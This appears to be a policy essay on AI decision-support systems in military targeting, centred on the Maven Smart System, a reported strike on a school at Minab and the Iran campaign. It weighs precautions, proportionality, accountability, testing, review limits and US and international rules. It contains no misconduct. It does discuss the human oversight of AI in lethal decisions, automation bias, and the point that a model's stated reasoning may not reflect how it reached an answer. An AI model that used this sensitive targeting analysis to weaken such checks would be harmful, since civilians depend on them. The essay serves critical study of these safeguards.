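Armies can destroy a city without finding individual targets. In March 1945, American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night. The law now forbids treating separate military targets in a city as a single one, so a government that wants to bomb heavily and stay within the law needs a long list of individual targets. Shereshevsky and Shany's argument is therefore strongest for governments that care about legality but little about restraint, since a government that cares about neither can bomb without a list.

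Better information could still reduce the harm from each strike. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE argues that, until there are data showing otherwise, nobody can dismiss the possibility that AI helps commanders consult more sources and comply better with the law. This is reasonable, but an increase in strikes can cancel the gain. If an army triples its strikes, deaths per strike must fall by two-thirds to keep total deaths the same. US strikes in Somalia more than doubled after Maven arrived, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by more than half. They rose instead, perhaps because of looser rules.

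The figures for Iran are harder to interpret. Shoker and Dorsey cite an Airwars count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths there in the first 40 days, and compare the tempo with the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a reported 300 civilians died each day. By those numbers, deaths in Iran averaged about 42 a day, one-seventh of the Iraqi rate. The comparison proves little for or against AI targeting, because the invasion of Iraq included a ground war and early counts are usually incomplete. Shoker and Dorsey are right that public evidence of fewer civilian casualties is poor.

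A tool reported by the Pentagon might help. A centre for civilian protection developed a "civilian environment layer" for the Maven Smart System and an AI assistant, which reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise, so an hour's work would take less than two minutes. Shoker and Dorsey object that this measures speed, not accuracy. The time saved would help civilians if analysts used it to check more buildings, but not if commanders used it to approve more strikes.

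### Precautions come before proportionality

Dorsey and Bo argue that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort the oversight that the law expects, especially the duty to take precautions, which is separate from proportionality. Suppose a commander judges a night attack on the suspected rocket store proportionate, with an estimate of six civilian casualties. The attack may still be unlawful, because he could have waited until daytime, when the estimate was two.

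Software that displays an expected death toll beside a limit directs attention to whether the harm is acceptable. Dorsey and Bo fear that armies will then spend their effort justifying harm they could have avoided. Their main case study is reported Israeli practice, so its factual claims are only as strong as the testimony behind them. The legal point doesn't depend on that testimony, because an officer who has checked a number against a cut-off has not yet considered a smaller bomb, a different hour or a warning call to the residents.

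The law requires armies to take feasible precautions, and Shoker and Dorsey argue that an army whose technology lets it take an extra precaution must meet a higher standard. If software can compare old and new pictures of every site overnight, lack of time becomes a much weaker excuse for not checking. Shoker and Dorsey also want states to prove that these systems can operate within the law before using them. By the same reasoning, armies should have to test their manual methods too, since a former Pentagon adviser found that the US military had never calibrated its formal casualty estimates against real outcomes.

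### Can a commander rely on software as on a staff officer?

One view is that a commander may rely on a tested program as she relies on her staff. She accepts a linguist's translation of an intercept and an engineer's blast estimate without redoing their work, and the law judges her by the information reasonably available at the time. If the program makes fewer mistakes than the officer who used to do the job, refusing to use it could put civilians at greater risk. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who remain responsible during a catapult launch from a carrier but must keep their hands off the control stick, because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely.

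But catapult launches happen thousands of times under similar conditions, and everyone sees at once whether the aircraft flies. Few targeting tools have a record like that. Shoker and Dorsey point out that companies test language models mainly in controlled, static settings and leave international law and military decision support out of the tests that determine whether a model is safe to sell. They argue that armies need to test the model together with its data, its screens, its users and the pace at which they work. IAPS notes that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision-support systems.

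A staff officer can also volunteer that he didn't look at the latest pictures, and his commander can dismiss him if he lies about it. Software may not show that it skipped a check, such as a check for stale records that some Maven users reportedly expected.

The US law-of-war manual requires good faith from commanders, which according to the Lieber Institute's *Assuming Risk* at least means considering the information reasonably available. A commander who deliberately stays ignorant of a system's limits would seem to fall short of that standard, while a briefing from someone who understands those limits would count in her favour. She should know where the system has failed and what it doesn't check, but she probably doesn't need to understand the mathematics.

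The answer also depends on the task. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. For example, an army first decides which members of a group it may lawfully attack, then whether a particular man is one of them, then where he is. Testers can measure how often a program finds the right house, and sometimes how often it classifies people correctly. No accuracy test can show whether the army may attack police officers, because that is a question of law.

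### Can a program weigh lives against rockets?

Proportionality is difficult even for a perfectly accurate program, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Suppose a program scores the rocket store's value at 12, predicts two civilian deaths and recommends an attack whenever the value exceeds the deaths multiplied by a weight. If the weight is 5, the civilian side comes to 10 and the program recommends the strike, but if the weight is 7, it comes to 14 and the program recommends against it. Whoever chose the weight made the proportionality judgement, perhaps years earlier and without knowing about the flats.

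Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, use formulas to show how doubt, military advantage and civilian harm affect one another, but insist that the formulas should not be used as mechanical calculations. They reject a single threshold of certainty for every attack and leave the decision to the "reasonable" commander. By that reasoning, nominating every target above a fixed threat score is too crude, because a depot beside a school calls for more care than an isolated one. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that using AI pushes these deliberately open rules towards mechanical application.

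One could object that commanders already use weights without stating them. A general who accepts 15 deaths for a junior fighter in one district and two in another has applied two rates, and a program could reveal the inconsistency. That would be a good use for it, but a program that accepted 15 deaths for a junior fighter in every district would be consistent, and its results would not necessarily be lawful.

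Wood and Rebera add that a targeting system may correctly identify lawful targets but miss reasons for sparing them. An example would be conscripts asleep in their barracks the night before a ceasefire. Wood and Rebera argue that AI can't have this kind of judgement, partly because anything people could reduce to rules would probably be in the software already. That inference is weak, since a language model can learn to list such reasons without anyone writing the rules. But listing reasons doesn't determine how much each should count, and an army still needs a person who must answer for that choice.

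### Who answers for a wrong estimate?

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, explains that an accident involving military AI is not a war crime if nobody had the required intent or knowledge, so there is often no one to convict. She is replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who observes that the same is true when a soldier makes an honest mistake, so machines add a problem only if they widen this accountability gap. A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 supports his point. It killed ten civilians because of a mistaken identification, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Bo answers that an existing gap is no reason to accept another, and that human and machine errors are now too closely linked to separate and compare. Programmers, data labellers and operators may each contribute to one wrong strike.

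The commander is the most natural person to hold responsible, since he can refuse the strike. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders are already liable for crimes by their troops that they knowingly fail to prevent or punish, and under this proposal courts would extend that liability to software. The analogy is awkward because software can't form a criminal intention and punishing it is meaningless. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders, but an official who bought the system years earlier can't stop a particular strike.

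Their other proposal, which is more workable, would make people liable as accessories if they knowingly relied on AI in ways that made unlawful outcomes more likely. A commander who used a target list after reading that it was years old could be liable, but a junior analyst who believed that the platform had checked the dates probably would not be. Courts would still have to decide how much added risk is enough, because almost any increase in tempo makes some mistake more likely.

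The analyst is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the file. Punishing her for missing an error would be unfair if someone else gave her only three minutes to check, but fair if she had an hour and a recent picture and used neither. The owner of a database has a separate duty to correct a record when someone reports a change. At Minab, an analyst noted the school in 2019, and the failure to update the record lasted longer than any decision about the strike.

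Militaries don't need a criminal conviction to assign responsibility. Kahn compares accidents involving autonomous systems to ships running aground, which militaries already have rules for handling. A military can remove an officer for poor supervision without proving that he meant harm. The state can also be responsible, even if no individual is guilty. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) finds that military AI raises no unique problems for state responsibility. Victims may still struggle to get compensation, especially if the state won't release its records.

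Suppliers are the hardest to hold responsible. Palantir has denied responsibility for the data in its platform, but a supplier knows best what its software does not check. American law takes this kind of knowledge into account for ordinary military equipment. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors from some lawsuits over designs that the government had approved, provided they had warned it of dangers that they knew about and it did not. It is unclear how far that reasoning would apply to a program that recommends targets.

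## Which safeguards keep human judgement in the decision?

Courts and inquiries deal with a wrong strike after it has happened. To prevent one, armies can change the display, the procedure or the staffing so that the person approving a target has the means and time to refuse it. Nobody appears to have published a trial of these safeguards in a working targeting headquarters, so the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, flight simulators and past mistakes.

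### Showing the source and age of the data

A screen can show who supplied a label, when, and on what basis. An officer learns much more about a suspected warehouse from "rocket store (one informant, March 2019)" than from "rocket store" alone. The date helps the officer spot a label that was once right but may no longer be.

If a share *r* of sites changes use each year and nobody updates the records, the chance that a record *n* years old is wrong is

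1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If 1% of the correct records became wrong each year (an invented rate), two or three of 1,000 initially correct records would be wrong after 90 days, 68 after seven years and 182 after twenty. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

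A date on the imagery might not have saved the school in Minab. The 2015 American instruction on casualty estimates already called for pictures only a few months old, yet the imagery used for the Minab strike was reportedly seven years old. Even a picture from 2019 should have shown the new fence and the football pitch, so somebody also needed to look at it closely.

Displaying a date takes no time, but finding the right one can be hard. The main US target database is from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. A date can also mislead if it records when someone last opened the file rather than when someone last examined the building.

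### Judging before seeing the score

An officer can write down her own estimate before seeing the software's score, which should reduce anchoring. The experimental support is weak, because people who committed to an answer first still usually changed it to match a robot that was only guessing. The written estimate is more useful as a record. If an officer raises her estimate of the chance that a site stores rockets from 30% to 85% after seeing a high score, her supervisor can ask what else she learned. With records from several hundred cases, a headquarters could check whether such changes made its officers' estimates more accurate.

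An officer who opens a folder from a machine-made list already knows that the software suspects the building. Headquarters could remove that certainty by mixing in folders on buildings it knows to be harmless. Airports similarly project images of fictional weapons onto security screeners' X-ray displays. Adding folders on 50 food wholesalers to 1,000 real ones would increase the reviewers' work by 5%. If the reviewers approved 20 of the 50 as targets, the commander would know that they catch about 60% of such mistakes. Headquarters would need a reliable way to keep the planted folders off the strike list.

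### A second check with different evidence

A second review of a target list needs a fresh source, such as a new picture or an informant. Suppose 50 targets on the list are wrong and the first reviewer catches 80% of them, leaving ten. An equally good second reviewer would leave only two if the reviewers made their mistakes independently. But if eight of the ten got through because the only picture was out of date, a second reviewer who studies the same picture will pass those eight again.

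Vetting by outside intelligence agencies can keep human judgement in American targeting decisions, but it is optional. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command requested vetting for the Iranian targets. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step before the first day of a new campaign.

A separate check on every target could double the staff time and would delay attacks on launchers that may drive away in ten minutes. A command could reduce the extra work and delay by requiring the check only for targets with old records, scores near the threshold or civilians nearby. The Minab target's record was old enough to require a check under this rule.

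### Limiting the number of targets per reviewer

To reduce hurried approval, a headquarters could limit each reviewer to 24 targets in a 12-hour shift, or one every half hour. A list of 1,000 targets would then need 42 reviewers for one shift, or 20 reviewers for a little over two shifts. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the people behind AI-supported systems may be unable to keep up.

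The limit of 24 targets is arbitrary, given the lack of published data on how review time affects mistakes. A headquarters could use planted folders to help choose a better one. Even with a limit, a bored reviewer can still approve 24 targets in ten minutes instead of using the time available.

How much a limit hampers operations depends on the kind of target. Staff can review a fixed site such as a naval base before a war begins, but a mobile launcher may be gone within the hour. The limit could therefore apply to planned strikes on fixed sites and exempt urgent self-defence.

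The harm from delaying strikes also depends on what the extra strikes achieve. Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Despite thousands of strikes in the opening month, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nearly nine months into the war. Slower strikes might have done no better, but the result makes it harder to assume that every delayed strike is a serious loss.

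### Training people and testing software

Training addresses misplaced trust by teaching officers where a system fails and having them practise catching its mistakes. Simulator experiments provide some evidence that this works. The training takes people away from their posts for a time but need not slow a strike.

A short course on automation bias can't replace a specialist who knows what a naval base looks like from above. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting posts.

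Testing under field conditions means running the software with its real data, users and pace of work. It can expose failures that a laboratory test misses, such as errors in detecting tanks in snow. If a program gets 300 independent, representative cases right, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because a program with a 1% error rate would do this only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Testers need a new set of cases for each setting, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a tool meant for another.

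Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend putting new decision-support tools into command centres during real operations, so that users gain experience and engineers get feedback. Human Rights Watch objects that armies can't substitute battlefield use for testing before they field a system. A command could meet part of the objection by running the software on live data, hiding its recommendations from the people who approve strikes, and having analysts compare the results later. This would delay the benefits of a good tool, and the command would need a separate exercise to learn how officers react to its advice.

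Tests also go out of date when the software changes. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said that Maven had moved off Anthropic's Claude models months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok "way faster". Neither remark covers how often the new models make mistakes. The military can infer little about those mistakes from whatever it had learned about Claude's.

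The Pentagon has weakened the office that oversees operational tests of its weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, although staffing later partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle across 173 weapon programmes and lacked the expertise to oversee some of them.

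### Comparing estimates with outcomes

A log can record the threat score, the casualty estimate, the officer's reasons and, later, what the strike destroyed and whom it killed. Without such a log, an army can't tell whether strikes estimated to cause two civilian casualties usually cause two or twenty. IAPS also wants armies to keep readable records of how a system reached its recommendation. These records would help investigators, though a language model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer.

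Saving a casualty estimate takes seconds. Finding out who died takes investigators, witnesses and sometimes months, but this happens after the strike, so it doesn't reduce the number of targets the military can attack. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that this count leaves out strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. No one can use such a total to test the estimates unless the Pentagon also publishes how many deaths it had predicted.

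### What changed after Minab

The public details of the changes come from Bloomberg's reporting, which The Yeshiva World summarised in *TARGETING OVERHAUL* on 22 September 2026. Palantir worked with Central Command and Pentagon staff on dozens of updates to the Maven Smart System. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian or military. Central Command also added more publicly available information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

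The changes are well suited to the failure. The school was easy to find online, so a working comparison with public sources should have raised a warning. The Yeshiva World doesn't report how old a record must be before Maven flags it, how many wrong records the new check catches, or who can dismiss a warning.

Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst drops a flagged target but nobody corrects the original record, the same wrong label can reappear on next month's list. The 2019 note shows how easily this could happen. A command could assign each flag to a named person with a deadline, and keep the target off the strike list until that person has resolved the flag.

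A check for stale data may also lead officers to trust a record more when the check doesn't flag it. Suppose 100 records wrongly label civilian sites as military. Sixty of the sites have a web page or map entry that the software can find, and 40 have none. Without the check, officers catch 60% of the errors in each group. With it, the software catches every error in the first group, but officers come to rely on it and catch only 20% of the errors in the second.

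| | Missed, site appears online | Missed, site doesn't appear online | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| New check, reviewers as careful as before | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| New check, reviewers less careful | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The check is worth having even in the last row, because the total number of mistakes falls from 40 to 32. But mistakes at sites with no online presence double, and many of those sites would be in poor or remote places. The numbers are invented, though the review by Lyell and Coiera gives some reason to expect reviewers to relax when a system is consistently accurate.

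A better display would distinguish "checked against a picture from last week, no conflict found" from "no recent picture available". This would take little time, and an officer would at least know which records she still had to check herself. Planted errors that the software can't detect would show whether she was still checking them.

### What US rules cover

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that a person has selected. It requires both to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". By IAPS's reading, the directive doesn't cover separate systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action, so it doesn't apply to the Maven Smart System when used for those tasks.

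IAPS would extend the directive to these systems. It proposes naming one accountable person for each engagement that uses AI-generated targets, and having people carefully review each of those targets at every stage of the targeting cycle. With 1,000 targets a day, four stages and 15 minutes per review, that would take 1,000 hours a day, or 100 people on ten-hour shifts. The US military could staff this, but 20 people could no longer do the work of 2,000.

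In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress ordered a common framework for assessing AI models. The Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme is meant to make systems safe and trustworthy, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, found problems with the programme's staffing and coordination. Both GAO and Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, report that the central office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February.

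The programme's main working council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the programme's plan were incomplete. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing problem, although officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

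GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. The Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where most targeting takes place. These ten projects, out of a reported 378, can't represent the whole department.

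The Pentagon has also cut the staff who specialised in civilian harm. A programme launched in 2022 called for detailed planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant can find information about a building faster, but people are still needed to object to a strike.

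### Bills in Congress and limits set by suppliers

In July 2026 three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source.

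The verification rule is more useful than the other requirement, which a 20-second approval might satisfy. But the outdated record of the Minab school was itself a non-AI source, so the rule would work better if it required recent evidence that the software hadn't already used.

House members also proposed amendments in June. Ansari (2026) sought an unclassified report on the accuracy of AI tools, including their false positives and whether any had selected targets without human confirmation. The report would not have slowed decisions, and it would have supplied figures that outsiders lack. Omar (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, asked how the military ensures human command responsibility for lethal autonomous weapons. That request does not cover software that only advises.

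Suppliers can set limits in their contracts, but the Pentagon has resisted this. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which led to a court fight. As Vincent describes them, neither restriction would have stopped Maven from recommending a school as a target for a person to approve.

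### International rules

The laws of war apply whether or not an army uses software, but no treaty deals specifically with AI decision-support systems. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched, covers military AI beyond weapons. It calls for testing, and for training that reduces the risk of automation bias, but it isn't legally binding. Human Rights Watch criticises such documents for their abstract language of "responsibility", which it thinks may obscure states' existing duties.

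The UN convened informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 under General Assembly resolution 80/58. The exchanges were not treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch used them to call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It would last until states had ensured meaningful human control, reliable and traceable systems, and a pace within "the cognitive capacities of users".

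### Should the limits be binding?

Supporters of binding rules doubt that armies will follow voluntary ones under pressure. A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that the executive can waive or quietly revise Pentagon directives without Congress. The civilian-harm programme ended three years after its launch, which supports this concern. Human Rights Watch adds that an army shouldn't create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse for skipping precautions. Binding rules would also help a careful commander, who could refuse to approve 200 targets in a shift without seeming slower than her colleagues.

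Opponents of these safeguards fear that an enemy who ignores the rules will act faster. Hegseth told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Stanley (2026) told a House committee that the number of Maven users had quadrupled and that its tools amplify human judgement. His figures show demand and scale, but they don't show that judgement has improved. The concern about an enemy is a stronger argument, because software is easy to hide and treaty inspectors can't count it as they count missiles. It applies most to air defence and mobile targets, and much less to a building that an army has had on file for ten years.

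A moratorium could also remove useful checks. If staff went back to spreadsheets, they might lose the software that compares old and new pictures, and manual targeting has hit an embassy and a hospital. Human Rights Watch's wording, "as the basis for targeting decisions", seems to allow software that only warns against striking a target. A law could make this explicit by letting a software warning alone delay a strike, while requiring fresh evidence checked by a person to add a target. False warnings would then protect some real rocket stores until an analyst dismissed the warnings.

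Lawmakers would also have trouble setting a fixed review time in law, because a depot in a desert needs less study than one beside a school. Duties to test a system before use, keep a log and recheck old records adapt more easily to different targets. An auditor can check that these duties were met without deciding how long an officer should think, if the audit office has enough staff and access to the secret files.
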